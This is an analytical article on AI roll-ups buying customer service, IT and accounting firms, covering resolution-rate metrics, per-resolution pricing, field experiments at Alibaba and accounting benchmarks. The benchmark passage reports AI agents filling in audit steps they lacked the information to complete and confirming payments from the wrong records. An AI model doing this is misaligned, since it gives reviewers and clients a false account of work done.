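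The AI's confidence is a poor guide when the policy is clear but the customer has a fair complaint. If the boots start to leak on day 32, the AI may have high confidence that the policy rules out a refund, while a good shop might make an exception. The shop could send every complaint about faulty goods to a person, which would cost more but lose fewer customers.

After a bad handover, the customer has to explain everything again. Crescendo says its human agents receive the customer's history, a summary of the problem, the relevant policy and a suggested next step. Their solution then goes back into the system to help with similar requests.

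### What a resolution rate can hide

The resolution rate is the share of requests the AI finishes without a person, and the handover rate is the share it passes to a person. The repeat contact rate is the share of customers who come back about the same problem within a set time, such as a week.

Suppose 1,000 customers contact a shop. The AI passes 300 of them to staff and closes the other 700 requests, so its resolution rate is 70%. But of those 700 customers, 100 give up and another 100 write again within a week. The AI therefore solved the problem at the first attempt for 500 customers, or 50% of the original 1,000.

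The repeat contacts can raise the resolution rate. If the software counts them as 100 new requests and closes those too, it has closed 800 out of 1,100, or 73%. A vendor that charges for each request would also earn more than if it had given a good answer the first time.

Vendors differ on when a request counts as resolved. Productlane, which sells an AI support agent, counts a request as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer worked or doesn't reply for 24 hours. Product Fruits, another software company, keeps the case open if the customer sends a follow-up message, complains or asks for a human within the first 24 hours. Neither rule would detect the problem if a customer is told that a refund will take five days and finds on day six that it hasn't come.

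The rate also depends on what people ask. Chandrasekaran (2024), a Crescendo founder, wrote in *Crescendo* that within weeks of starting work for Rio, a consumer electronics company and early client, the AI contained 90% of questions from people who had not yet bought anything, but only 60% from people who had. "Contained" usually means that the conversation ended without reaching a person, which is easier than solving the problem. If half of Rio's questions came before a purchase, the overall rate would be 75%. If a big advertising campaign raised that share to 80%, the overall rate would reach 84% with no improvement in the AI.

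### Crescendo and PartnerHero

Crescendo had 20 employees when it bought PartnerHero in October 2024. PartnerHero added 3,000 support staff and more than 200 clients, including Airtable, Khan Academy and Udemy, according to Crescendo (2024). This single purchase made Crescendo's workforce about 150 times larger, although PYMNTS described the company as one of several built by buying small businesses one at a time.

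Crescendo didn't disclose the price. It had raised $50 million in total to complete the purchase and pay for growth, and investors valued the combined company at $500 million. Chandrasekaran put its annual recurring revenue at over $50 million, so the valuation was nearly ten times revenue. Crescendo's chief executive, Matt Price, told Celesta Capital, one of its investors, in *Redefining Customer Service with AI + Humans* (2025) that outsourcers usually sell for about one times revenue. The valuation is an extreme case of re-rating. It reflected what investors expected from the AI, since Crescendo had not yet moved PartnerHero's clients onto its software, a process that was still under way six months later.

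Chowdhry (2026) reported in *Crescendo* that the company had passed $100 million in annual recurring revenue "in under two years" by April 2026. Revenue was already about half that when Crescendo bought PartnerHero, so it roughly doubled in the 18 months after the purchase, half the three years Bhargava had targeted. Bhargava also wanted costs to rise by only 20%, but Crescendo hasn't published its costs.

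Crescendo's number of clients may have fallen over the same period. PartnerHero alone brought more than 200, but Crescendo now advertises "150+" customers worldwide. It may have lost or dropped some smaller clients, or started counting differently.

### Charging per resolved request

An outsourcer that charges by the hour, like a law firm that does so, can lose revenue when AI speeds up its work. Suppose it bills $12 an hour for an agent who handles four requests an hour, or $3 a request. If AI helps the agent handle eight, the client pays $1.50 a request, and the outsourcer loses half its revenue unless the client sends more work. If it charged a fixed $3 for each resolved request instead, it would keep the saving.

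An earlier version of Crescendo's price page, *Pricing*, listed $2.99 per resolution, with plans starting at just under $12,000 a month for 4,000 resolutions. The price included a team of human agents that several clients shared. Clients could pay extra for a dedicated team, additional languages or unusually busy months.

By August 2026, Crescendo's published price was $1.25 per "solve" plus a service fee of at least $2,900 a month, according to *Crescendo AI pricing in 2026* (Kharisma, 2026). Kharisma works for a competitor, eesel AI, but documents the figures in detail. The monthly bill for 4,000 requests would fall from $11,960 to $7,900. However, the new price covered only the AI, and Crescendo gave no price for the version with human agents. Crescendo had taken the pricing page down by October.

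The monthly fee also weakens the promise that clients pay only for results. If the AI solved 1,000 issues in a month, the client would pay $4,150, and 70% of that would be due even if the AI had solved none.

Charging per request creates a new incentive to close requests quickly and keep them away from human agents, who cost more than software. In Crescendo (2025), a press release, Price warned that paying for "AI bot solves" can lead to poor results for customers. But Kharisma found that Crescendo's own pricing page later used "solve" without defining it, so a buyer couldn't tell whether a reopened request would count twice. The company now says that one inquiry counts as one conversation even if it moves from chat to email.

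Crescendo's main protection for clients is a guarantee that credits them for any interaction with a predicted satisfaction score of two or lower, under terms published in October 2025 (Crescendo, 2025). Software estimates the score from the conversation, so the score can cover customers who never answer a survey. But a customer who seems satisfied at the end of a chat may be angry a week later if a refund hasn't arrived. The terms also let Crescendo adjust the number of unhappy interactions before it issues the credit, so clients would do well to compare the scores with their own surveys and repeat contacts.

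It is also unclear which interactions the guarantee covers. Crescendo's *Total Outcome Guarantee* first limits the promise to requests the AI resolved, but later says it includes requests people resolved.

### Crescendo's results

Crescendo reports that its AI resolves about 70% of requests, by which it means completing the whole task. *Managed Services As Software Offer A Vision For The Future*, an article from the research firm Forrester, reports that the company promised 50 to 70%, so 70% may be closer to a good result than a typical one.

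Results vary widely by client. *How Crescendo Drives AI for CX Outcomes* (Price, 2026) says the AI resolves 65% of requests at Rachio, which makes smart irrigation systems, and handles half the email at Kiki Milk. Crescendo reports resolution rates of 75% at Stewart Golf and 85% at IDEO U, an online learning business. Crescendo chose which clients to feature and doesn't give their repeat contact rates alongside these figures. Buyers can't easily find evidence elsewhere, because the review site G2 had no reviews of Crescendo in October 2026, according to Kharisma.

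The most useful result may be from EVPassport, because Price gives a starting figure. Customer satisfaction there rose from 40% to 70% within five months. EVPassport is only one client, though, and 30% of its customers were presumably still not satisfied.

Crescendo's margins are harder to judge. PYMNTS, citing InfoWorld, put the outsourcing industry's usual margin at 10 to 15%. Price told Celesta Capital that outsourcers have EBITDA margins of about 15%, and that Crescendo raises gross margins to over 60% at the ones it buys. An outsourcer's gross margin is already higher than its EBITDA margin, so these figures don't show a fourfold improvement. At that point Crescendo had bought only PartnerHero and was still moving its clients, so the 60% was at least partly a plan.

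The plan is believable at the old price of $2.99. A 60% gross margin leaves about $1.20 per request for direct costs. If people handle 30% of requests and the AI costs almost nothing, the company can spend up to $4 on each request that people handle. The combined company's $50 million in revenue came to roughly $17,000 a year for each support worker, or about $8 an hour, and their average pay must have been lower. So $4 would buy at least half an hour of work, which is enough for many requests. If people handled half of all requests, the company could spend up to $2.40 on each of those, which would buy about 18 minutes of work at the same rate.

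Benaich and Mrkšić (2025) doubt the broader idea that AI will turn low-margin service firms into high-margin software companies. Benaich is an investor, and Mrkšić is the chief executive of the AI company PolyAI. They argue that the most successful service firms use AI to help their staff instead of replacing them. Crescendo would say it does both, since AI also helps the agents who take the remaining calls.

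Crescendo may not need to buy many more call centers. In June 2026, the outsourcer Alorica agreed to resell Crescendo's software and supply human agents to Crescendo's clients (Willing, 2026, *Alorica and Crescendo Partner to Bring AI into Live Enterprise Service Channels*). Alorica has more than 100,000 employees and was already an investor in Crescendo. The deal gives Crescendo access to far more agents than PartnerHero had, without the cost of employing them. Crescendo called itself an outsourcer in 2024 but now says it isn't one. If it grows mainly by selling software through companies like Alorica, it won't be much of a roll-up either.

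### Titan and RFA

A typical IT request might come from a new analyst at a hedge fund who can't open a folder of deal documents. An AI agent can read the request, check the fund's instructions and ask the right manager for approval. Once the manager agrees, the agent changes the permission and closes the ticket (the record of the request).

In CRN's *Titan Scores $74M Funding To Build AI Platform And Acquire MSPs*, Titan co-founder David Heffernan gave similar examples, including assigning software licenses and resetting permissions. Each task is simple, but a provider with hundreds of clients has to keep track of hundreds of sets of instructions. AI can also detect when tickets from several clients have the same cause, such as a fault in their email service, and help engineers fix it for all of them.

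Titan tested its software with several providers before it bought one. In August 2025 it announced $74 million in funding, led by General Catalyst, and the purchase of RFA, which has served hedge funds and other investment firms for over 35 years. General Catalyst's *Our Investment in Titan* (2025) reports more than 40,000 managed service providers in the US, with combined revenue of over $80 billion. They average about $2 million each, so many small firms are left to buy.

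Titan's automation target is lower than Crescendo's. General Catalyst believes AI could streamline up to 30% of the client workload, Private Equity Wire reported. It also sees potential for net profit margins to triple, which could require streamlining more than 30%. At a provider with a 10% margin, costs would have to fall from 90% to 70% of revenue. If labor is 60% of costs, the provider would need to cut labor costs by 37%, before paying for the software. With a starting margin of 5%, a cut of about 18% would be enough. The provider could also raise its margin by serving more clients with the same staff.

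Tickets may be a fairly small part of RFA's work. The company handles about 100,000 a year and has around 300 employees, according to Hedgeweek, or little more than one ticket per employee each working day. Many employees must therefore spend most of their time on other work. If the average ticket took an hour, handling all of them would take about 50 people working full-time. Automating 30% of the tickets would then free about 15 people, or 5% of the staff. To save 30% of all the work, Titan would also have to automate much of what RFA does outside the help desk.

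At RFA, AI agents now gather information about faults and compare signals from different systems, while engineers check the findings and decide what to do, according to ChannelE2E's *RFA launches AI-native MSP platform for financial services firms*. RFA also charges clients for help with their own use of ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft Copilot. That business could grow even if AI never saves RFA's help desk much time.

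### Shield's 36-fold claim

Shield has grown faster by acquisition. It launched in 2025 with four IT firms and over $100 million from Thrive Holdings and its partner ZBS Partners. Thrive invested another $100 million in February 2026, when Shield had nine firms, about 1,500 clients and over $100 million in yearly revenue, according to Shield Technology Partners' *Shield Raises $100 Million From Thrive Holdings* (2026). Business of Tech (2026), an IT industry publication, put the total investment at $200 million. By August, Shield had around 20 firms. Bloomberg Law's *Thrive Holdings Makes a $100 Million Bet on AI for IT Help* (2026) describes Shield as buying stakes, so it may not own all of each firm.

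Shield and OpenAI have built two tools for these firms. Sentinel sorts incoming tickets by urgency and sends each to a suitable engineer. Spectre lets an engineer direct AI agents that resolve some of the tickets. In February, Shield said the tools had cut engineers' median resolution time by more than half for "several tasks". By August, it was claiming that help desk resolution had become 36 times faster.

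The Next Web called the August figure "a ratio without a starting number". Without that number, a 36-fold improvement could be large or small in absolute terms, as these imaginary tickets show.

| Ticket | Time to resolve before | Time to resolve with AI | Most engineer time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A password reset that an engineer did at once | 3 minutes | 5 seconds | 3 minutes |
| A folder request that waited overnight for 10 minutes of work | 12 hours | 20 minutes | 10 minutes |
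| A software fault that an engineer worked on for most of a day | 6 hours | 10 minutes | 6 hours |

An overnight ticket is the most likely source of such a large ratio. The AI takes twice as long as the engineer would have, but it starts immediately, so the client is much happier even though the firm saves only ten minutes of wages.

The overall time saved also depends on how many tickets became faster. If all tickets originally took equally long, and AI made a tenth of them 36 times faster and left the rest unchanged, the average time would fall by less than 10%. The comparison could also be unfair if Shield compared the easy tickets that AI resolves with an earlier average that included hard ones.

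The February claim sounds less impressive but is more informative, because it uses a specific measure and is explicitly limited to some tasks. To show that the tools raise profit, Shield could publish engineer hours per client before and after it introduced the tools, along with the share of tickets that clients reopened.

### Why IT providers have more control

An IT provider usually manages its clients' computers, user accounts and networks, so it can connect AI to most of the systems it needs. A call center outsourcer works in systems its clients control. If a client won't let the AI issue refunds, the AI can only explain the refund policy and pass the customer on.

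Crescendo's guarantee shows how much it relies on its clients. It promises to start within 30 days, but only if the client gives Crescendo access to its systems and answers approval requests within 24 hours. In March 2026, Price presented working within a client's existing tools as an advantage. Crescendo now offers to replace many of those tools with its own, which would give it more control. The client would still decide which customers get refunds, and could take the work elsewhere.

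IT providers also have a better reason to prevent problems. A provider that charges a recurring fee earns the same whether a client sends 250 tickets a year or 100, so it profits from fixing whatever causes them. Crescendo charges per request, so it earns less if the shop rewrites a confusing return policy and fewer customers need help, though it might still suggest the change to keep the client.

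The IT provider's wider access makes its mistakes more dangerous. If Crescendo's AI wrongly refuses a refund, it angers one customer, but an AI agent that gives the wrong person access to a hedge fund's files could expose the firm's trading plans. Some tickets that take only a minute to complete will therefore still need an engineer's approval.

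## How far does independent evidence support the reported gains?

As of early December 2026, no one had published an independent study of the firms that AI roll-ups have bought. The firms' owners and their investors reported nearly all the gains. When Thrive Holdings published its results for tax returns and help desks in August, The Next Web found that none had been audited or had a published baseline.

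Other buyers' claims are just as hard to check. Bhargava told Loizos that Titan's pilots had automated 38% of a typical IT provider's tasks, but those tasks could take up much more or much less than 38% of its working hours. Gruve, an IT consulting startup backed by Mayfield, bought a security consulting firm with $5 million in revenue. Gruve's founders said they raised that to $15 million within six months, at an 80% gross margin, but growth that fast probably came more from new sales than from saved labor.

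Outside researchers have tested similar tools at other companies. Their results make moderate gains believable, but none of the researchers found that output came close to doubling across a whole workforce.

### What a fair test would need

Thrive could test its tax software fairly with little extra work. It owns more than 50 accounting firms and can't convert them all at once, so it could choose at random which get the software this season and which wait a year. Random selection would keep the most eager and best-run firms from all going first.

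The firms that wait for AI should also belong to Thrive. A new owner may raise prices or send work abroad in the same year that it installs AI, and a comparison with independent practices could not separate the effects of these changes. That comparison would still show investors whether ownership adds anything, because independent practices can buy AI tools too.

The test would have to count the hours of everyone who works on a return, including reviewers, central teams and staff in other countries. It would also have to count the full cost of the AI, including the salaries of OpenAI's engineers, which may not appear in any accounting firm's expenses.

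Quality takes longer to measure. A fair test would count the mistakes revealed by amended returns and letters from the tax authority, which can take years to arrive. Thrive would also need to record how many clients leave and how much they paid, since one large client can be worth more than ten small ones.

### Two experiments at Alibaba

The Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba has run tests much like this in customer service. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, studied 647 workers who answered customers' chats on Alibaba's marketplace Taobao in August 2024. Alibaba randomly assigned 302 of them to supervise an AI agent that could handle a whole chat, while the other 345 handled every chat themselves. The test delayed the agent's full launch by only 17 days.

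Alibaba's average customer chat became 3.2% shorter with the AI, a saving of about 15 seconds. Customers were about as likely as before to return with the same problem within a week. The saving was small partly because Alibaba gave the AI only standard requests, which made up 5.8% of all chats. Those chats became 16.8% shorter, but their average rating fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale.

The table shows what happened in the chats that the AI started. Wang and colleagues compared them with similar chats that a person handled from the beginning.

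| How the chat went | Share of the AI's chats | Length | Customer rating | Repeat contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI finished alone | 35% | 64.6% shorter | 0.86 points lower | No clear change |
| The system detected a request beyond the AI's abilities, and a worker took over | 44% | 19.1% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| A worker chose to step in | 12% | 9.5% longer | 0.52 points lower | Perhaps slightly fewer |
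| The system detected a frustrated customer, and a worker took over | 9% | 40.8% longer | 0.93 points lower | 6 percentage points more |

When the AI finished a chat alone, customers gave much lower ratings but came back no more often. The AI seems to have solved their problems about as well as a person would, but in a way they liked less. An outsourcer that reports only its resolution rate would count these chats as successes.

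Handovers went worst when customers were frustrated. By then the conversation had usually gone on for some time, and the workers who took over sent fewer messages and offered fewer solutions than in other handovers. A call center could pass customers to a person sooner, which would lower its resolution rate but might help its clients keep more customers.

The AI in this experiment is more than two years old, and a system from late 2026 would probably finish more chats without human help. Crescendo says its AI resolves about 70% of requests. Only a new experiment could show whether customers like the newer systems better.

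Alibaba had tested a more modest tool earlier that year. It drafted a diagnosis and a solution at the start of each chat, and the worker decided whether to use them. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) followed 5,940 workers with less than a year's experience. Those who had the tool identified the customer's problem 8.2% faster, but their chats were only 1.1% shorter. Ratings rose slightly, and repeat contacts stayed about the same. Workers used the drafts in only about a fifth of their chats, so the saving in those chats was probably larger.

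The best-known study of AI in customer service, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), found a bigger effect with an older model. It covered 5,172 support agents whose employer introduced an AI assistant in stages. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues an hour, equivalent to 13% less time on each. The figure is a poor guide to what AI can do now, because the assistant ran on a version of GPT-3 and the data start in fall 2020 (Business Data Solutions, *Brynjolfsson, Li & Raymond — Generative AI at Work*, 2026).

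Both assistants helped the weaker agents most, while the best agents' work got somewhat worse. Ni and colleagues suspect that the tool disrupted the best agents' routines, because those agents spent more time in other chats and answered more slowly. A call center with many new employees may therefore gain more from an assistant than one with experienced staff.

### What accountants report

Accounting has no published experiment on this scale. The closest study, *Human + AI in Accounting* (Choi and Xie, 2025), surveyed 277 accountants and analyzed records from 79 small and midsize firms. A company that sells AI accounting software supplied the records.

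Accountants who used AI supported 55% more clients a week, but the number of different clients was not significantly higher, according to CFO Brew (2025). They may have dealt with each client more often. That would not be enough for a roll-up that expects each accountant to serve two or three times as many different clients.

The AI users also moved 8.5% of their time, about three and a half hours in a 40-hour week, from routine work to higher-level tasks, but they still worked those hours. They reported 21% more billable hours and closed their monthly books 7.5 days sooner, according to the Journal of Accountancy. An earlier close is useful to a client, but part of the 7.5 days saved may have been time when nobody was working on the books.

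AI may not have caused all of these differences, because the firms chose whether to use it and well-organized firms may have been quicker to start. Choi and Xie recognized this and registered a plan to recruit about 300 accountants for an experiment in which only some would have AI. Their survey also relies on accountants' own reports about three consecutive workweeks. Nearly all of these accountants already used the partner company's software, according to the economics blog post *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025), so the survey probably missed people who had tried such tools and given up.

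Stanford GSB reported that experienced accountants gained more from AI than junior staff did, the opposite of the pattern in customer service. Senior accountants stepped in when the software's confidence was low, while junior staff more often accepted answers it had flagged as uncertain. Accountants have to notice when a plausible number is wrong, whereas support agents can often send the AI's suggestion unchanged. This could be a problem for buyers like Numica, because the retiring owners may be the people best able to check the software.

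### How accurate are AI agents at accounting?

Newer benchmarks test AI agents on realistic accounting tasks. They cover more recent AI than the workplace studies do, but the agents work without an accountant's help.

*FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on filling in audit workpapers, the spreadsheets in which junior auditors record what they checked. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, met 96% of the individual criteria but met all of them on only 69% of the workpapers. When it tried each workpaper eight times, it succeeded every time on only 44% of them.

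This model took about 11 minutes per attempt, at a cost of $3.30. Auditors on the project estimated that the same work would take them two to twelve hours, not counting senior review or corrections. That is a large saving on the first draft. But a third of the workpapers contain a mistake, and the reviewer doesn't know in advance which ones, so someone has to check them all.

Some of the mistakes are easy to overlook. Across the models, agents sometimes confirmed a payment from the client's own list of receipts instead of a bank statement. They also filled in steps they lacked the information to complete, rather than leaving them open. Huang and colleagues add that the agents explained too much and wrote in fragments, which made their work slower to review. Several of the researchers worked for Modus Audit, an audit software company.

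Agents did worse at bookkeeping in *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026), a test from Mercor and the finance software company Ramp. Its 160 tasks include matching accounts and recording expenses at month-end. The best model met 56.4% of the criteria, and no model got more than 2.6% of the tasks fully right in all eight attempts. The tests date from July 2026 and newer models have come out since, so these scores probably understate what current models can do.

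Roll-ups could reasonably answer that they build software for one trade around a general model, rather than just giving the model a pile of files. Benchek and colleagues tried a small version of this by running the models in a setup modeled on Ramp's own, and the average score rose by only 1.2 percentage points. But the setup left out specialized skills and any way to learn from past work. Thrive attributes Tax AI's improvement to learning from past work.

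Good software around a model can make it much better at calculating tax. Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law And Order*, tested AI on 51 tax returns that accountants had written. The best model working directly from the instructions got 66% of the returns exactly right, even with web search. When AI instead turned the tax forms into a computer program and corrected it against sample returns, the program got all 51 right. The result is impressive, but the test was small. A program that got one return in 50 wrong would still have about a one-in-three chance of a perfect score.

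The study by Han and colleagues also doesn't confirm Thrive's reported accuracy, because they gave the AI clean figures. Tax AI's harder job is to find those figures in clients' files, since ordinary tax software can already do the calculations.

### Evidence from IT support

Studies of IT support are smaller and depend more on estimates. *VIGIL* (2026) describes a pilot of an AI system that diagnoses faults on employees' computers. The median diagnosis took 36.5 seconds. In past cases, support workers spent a median of 26.5 minutes with the user. The developers assumed that a tenth of that time was spent on diagnosis, and concluded that the AI was at least four times as fast.

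On the same assumption, the AI would save about two of the 26.5 minutes, or 8%. The saving would be larger if diagnosis usually takes more than a tenth of the time.

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) reports how long analysts in a security team took to close 108 tickets with an AI assistant. The assistant's three heaviest users appeared to save 30 to 50% of their time, but that range comes mostly from their own estimates. One of them took a median of 20.6 minutes per ticket with the assistant, within the 20 to 30 minutes the analyst gave for a complex ticket, so the recorded times don't clearly confirm a saving. Neither study found a gain close to the 36-fold one Shield claims.

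### Why the firm saves less than the task

If AI halves the time spent on tasks that fill 40% of an eight-hour day, it saves 1.6 hours, or 20% of the day. Even if it did those tasks 36 times faster, it would save only 39% of the day, because the other 60% would take as long as before.

The 20% saving also depends on the AI handling every case and its work needing no checking. Suppose a quarter of the cases are too unusual for the AI and take as long as before. The saving falls to 1.2 hours. If the employee then spends half an hour checking the rest, it falls to 0.7 hours, or about 9% of the day. If only half of the firm's employees do this kind of work, the firm saves a little over 4% of its total hours.

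Exceptions can take even longer to handle than this example assumes. At Alibaba, chats that workers took over from the AI lasted longer than they would have if a person had handled them from the start, because the worker had to read the earlier conversation and the customer had already spent time with the AI.

The arithmetic can also leave out some benefits. Chats handled without Alibaba's AI became 1.8% shorter and got slightly better ratings, because workers switched away from them less often. By a rough weighting, these chats account for more than half of the overall 3.2% saving because there were so many of them.

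The gains would also be larger if more of the work suited AI. If 60% of Alibaba's chats had qualified for the AI instead of 5.8%, and nothing else had changed, the average chat would have become about 11% shorter. But shorter chats don't automatically cut wage costs. Alibaba paid its workers per chat, including for the AI's chats.

### The workslop survey

Checking also takes time when someone passes on AI output without reading it properly. BetterUp, which sells coaching and workplace software, and Stanford's Social Media Lab call such output "workslop" if it looks finished but leaves the real work to someone else. They surveyed 1,150 full-time US desk workers online in August and September 2025.

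In BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it’s costing millions*, 40% of the workers surveyed said they had received AI-generated workslop in the past month, and each case took about two hours to sort out. Respondents estimated that, on average, 15.4% of the work they received was workslop, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated "workslop" is costing companies millions and hurting team morale, study finds*.

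BetterUp estimates that workslop costs $186 a month per employee, and $9 million a year for a company with 10,000 employees. But $9 million a year is only $75 a month for each of 10,000 employees. The two figures are consistent if the $186 applies only to the 40% who received workslop. Loizos reported that the researchers calculated the $186 from respondents' own estimates of their time and their reported salaries.

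The survey is good evidence that many office workers have dealt with bad AI output. It can't show whether AI makes companies less productive, because the cost estimate leaves out the time AI saves. People also had to fix their colleagues' poor work before AI, and some of what they now call workslop may be ordinary carelessness. BetterUp also has a commercial interest in the problem, since it presents its own platform as a solution.

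An AI roll-up can prevent workslop in some ways that an ordinary office can't. It can build the software so that every number comes with its source, as Thrive does with Tax AI, and decide who has to review the result. Bhargava told Loizos that the survey supports General Catalyst's approach, because if any large company could add AI successfully by hiring consultants, there would be less reason to buy firms and send in specialist engineers. That is a fair argument that the work is hard, but it doesn't show that General Catalyst's companies do it better.

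### Gains across whole companies

Large savings from AI should eventually appear in companies' overall results. *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026), a review of research on AI in organizations, includes a study of European and US firms from 2019 to 2024. The study found that adopting AI raised labor productivity by about 4%, mostly in large firms, as companies invested more per worker.

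For the imaginary firm with $6 million in labor costs, a 4% gain would be worth about $0.23 million a year, less than the $0.3 million it spends on AI software. A roll-up therefore has to do much better than the average company that adopts AI. That may be possible, since the study's data end before the most capable AI agents arrived. The weaker results at small firms could favor roll-ups if they occur because a small practice can't afford its own engineers. But small firms may also have less repetitive work for AI to take over.

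*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) finds that large US companies using AI more deeply didn't consistently have higher revenue per employee. AI may still have helped, because companies with less productive workers may have had more reason to adopt it.

In a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, published in February 2026, 69% of firms used AI but 80% had not yet seen a measurable effect on productivity, according to Development Corporate's business blog post *The AI ROI Business Data That’s Inconvenient for Every Vendor*. Many of those firms had probably given employees a chatbot and changed little else. Roll-ups say they can do better because they control how the whole firm works. They could test this claim with the hours, errors and client records of the firms they already own.

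## What could keep the savings from becoming profit?

If AI saves an accounting firm thousands of hours, its new owner may not keep the savings. Competitors may cut their prices, or the seller may already have collected the gain through a high sale price. Benaich and Mrkšić (2025) argue in detail in *‘AI roll-up’ investors think services firms can trade more like software companies* that AI roll-ups will disappoint their investors.

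They describe a plan in which an investor buys a call center or accounting company for about one year's revenue, uses AI to raise its EBITDA margin from 10–15% to 40% or more, and sells it at a software company's multiple. Mrkšić's company, PolyAI, sells AI to call centers, so he gains if investors prefer software companies to roll-ups. But PolyAI also has relevant experience. In 2019 it spent six months considering whether to buy call centers, visited more than ten of them and decided against it.

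### Firms that bill by the hour

Benaich and Mrkšić argue that most service businesses bill by the hour, so they lose revenue when their work gets faster. PolyAI found that outsourcers promised new technology to win contracts, then went back to billing as many hours as they could.

Buyers answer that they can charge for results. Jenkins (2026) argues in *The Rise of AI-Native Services*, an article from the investment firm Alumni Ventures, that each result can then bring in revenue while taking less and less human labor. Crescendo, for example, charges for each request it resolves.

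With a fixed price, the firm also earns less per hour when a job runs long. Suppose a practice charges $1,500 for a tax return that takes ten hours. If AI cuts the work to seven hours, the practice earns $214 an hour instead of $150. But a client with a box of unsorted receipts might need 20 hours of work, which would bring the practice only $75 an hour. A roll-up can bear this risk better than a small practice because it prepares thousands of returns and has records of how long each kind takes.

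Hourly billing is a smaller problem than Benaich and Mrkšić suggest, since many of the firms AI roll-ups buy don't use it. Rental agencies usually take a share of the rent, and managed service providers charge a recurring fee. The problem is more serious for outsourcers and law firms. Even they can solve it by changing how they charge, at least until clients learn how little time the work now takes and ask for a discount.

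### Clients who control the work

An outsourcer needs its clients' permission to automate work in their systems. PolyAI's board papers concluded that outsourcers were "not trusted to innovate, not rewarded for innovating, and not allowed to innovate".

Contracts have also become shorter. Benaich and Mrkšić write that ten-year terms were once normal, but three years or less is increasingly common. Suppose an outsourcer spends $600,000 connecting its AI to a client's systems and then saves $300,000 a year. After subtracting the initial expense, it gains $2.4 million over ten years but only $300,000 over three. If the client takes the first year of a three-year contract to approve the connection, the outsourcer only breaks even.

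Short contracts can help a buyer with good AI, though, because its competitors' clients can also leave sooner. Clients may also have become more willing to allow the use of AI. A shop that wouldn't let AI handle refunds in 2019 may now ask for it.

Call centers need their clients' permission to let AI answer the phone, which is a good reason to be careful about buying them. Permission matters much less in accounting, where the firm chooses its own software. Companies that sell AI software, such as PolyAI, also need the client's permission before their AI can answer calls.

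### Competitors with the same AI

OpenAI owns part of Thrive Holdings but also sells its models to Thrive's competitors. Friedman argues in the opinion essay *AI rollups won't work* that any advantage from using AI agents is easy to copy, and that as competitors adopt them, prices fall across the trade and clients get most of the benefit.

Anagh Prasad of the venture firm Accel expects every service company to adopt AI eventually (Retterath, 2026, *How to Find Exceptional People, Point Nine's AI Stack, Pricing AI*). The advantage of moving early would therefore be temporary, but a company could use it to build a brand, collect useful data and find ways to reach customers. Prasad favors roll-ups in trades such as accounting and wealth management, where clients rarely switch firms and a new firm would grow slowly.

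The buyer's early lead has to last long enough for the savings to pay for the software. If a buyer spends $1.2 million to rebuild a firm's work and saves $0.6 million a year, it needs two years of steady prices to break even. In the example of the $12 million firm, a 6% price cut canceled the whole saving.

Loyal clients would slow such a price cut because they don't compare offers every year. But loyalty also makes it harder for a roll-up to take clients from other firms, and General Catalyst's companies are counting on new clients to fill the hours that AI frees up.

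Clients can also use AI instead of hiring the firm. In *AI-Powered Roll-ups Part VII*, a collection of lessons from founders, Patwa warns that small businesses may get insurance or legal advice directly from a chatbot. He advises buyers to consider obscure trades, where fewer companies sell ready-made AI tools and fewer investors bid for the firms.

Falling prices are probably the most serious threat to AI roll-ups, because they could eliminate the profit even if the software works. Better AI models make the threat worse, since competitors then need less specialized software to catch up. Investors have a good argument that prices will take time to fall in accounting, but no strong evidence of how long.

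### Will investors pay software prices?

Benaich and Mrkšić compared the valuation multiples of large listed companies in 2025. Concentrix, Genpact and Infosys, service companies that had invested heavily in automation, traded at 5 to 23 times EBITDA. The software companies Salesforce, ServiceNow and Workday traded at 22 to 92 times.

The "69x valuation canyon" between software and service companies is apparently 92 minus 23, which compares only the highest multiple in each group. The two ranges overlap slightly, since the lowest software multiple was below the highest service multiple.

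Concentrix is a better example for their argument. It had deployed generative AI for over 1,000 customers, but its margin stayed at around 10% and its valuation multiple remained in the low single digits. A roll-up investor could answer that Concentrix added AI to its old business without rebuilding it, but selling a lot of AI clearly wasn't enough to raise the company's margin.

The multiple matters less if the margin reaches 40%. Suppose an investor pays $100 million for an outsourcer with $100 million in revenue. At a 40% margin, it earns $40 million a year. It would be worth $800 million at a software multiple of 20. Even at a multiple of six, which Benaich and Mrkšić give as typical for outsourcers, it would be worth $240 million. If the margin reaches only 20%, the company is worth $120 million at a multiple of six, and the cost of the software could use up the $20 million gain.

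Benaich and Mrkšić accept that AI roll-ups may make money, but at best as private equity with better technology. That seems right as long as buyers of these companies still see them as service firms. A return of 2.4 times would please many private equity investors, but venture capital funds need much larger gains from their best companies because many of the others fail.

Even the lower multiple isn't certain. Patwa says private equity funds are increasingly avoiding industries that AI could disrupt, so a founder who buys firms at four times EBITDA and plans to sell them at eight may not find a buyer.

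PolyAI's valuation doesn't settle whether AI companies should buy call centers. Benaich and Mrkšić put it at over $500 million in 2025 and cite it as evidence that PolyAI was right not to buy any, but investors had valued Crescendo at $500 million in 2024, when it did buy one.

### Combining dozens of firms

A roll-up with 50 accounting firms may inherit 50 ways of naming files, recording hours and charging clients. Friedman argues that this makes AI harder to use because agents depend on good records, and that the buyer has to standardize both the old routines and the new software. The savings can disappear while the costs of combining the firms keep growing.

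Buying quickly makes the problem worse. Beacon, an AI roll-up that buys small software companies, was acquiring about one a week in June 2026 (Dina, 2026, *Beacon raises $225M for its 'anti-PE' AI roll-up*). If each took six months to bring into the group, Beacon would be working on about 26 at a time. A small software company may need less rebuilding than an accounting practice, but it still needs some of the managers' attention.

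Important people may also leave. Friedman warns that employees often lose motivation and clients drift away after a founder sells. Hammer, Marcotty-Dehm and colleagues (2022), in *Pricing and Value Creation in Private Equity-backed Buy-and-Build Strategies*, interviewed 32 private equity professionals about "buy-and-build", the industry's name for a roll-up. On average, the interviewees said 63% of senior managers stay on at the start of such a deal, compared with 75% in other buyouts. Some departures are deliberate, because the new owners want stronger managers. But in a small practice, a departing manager may be the person the clients trust.

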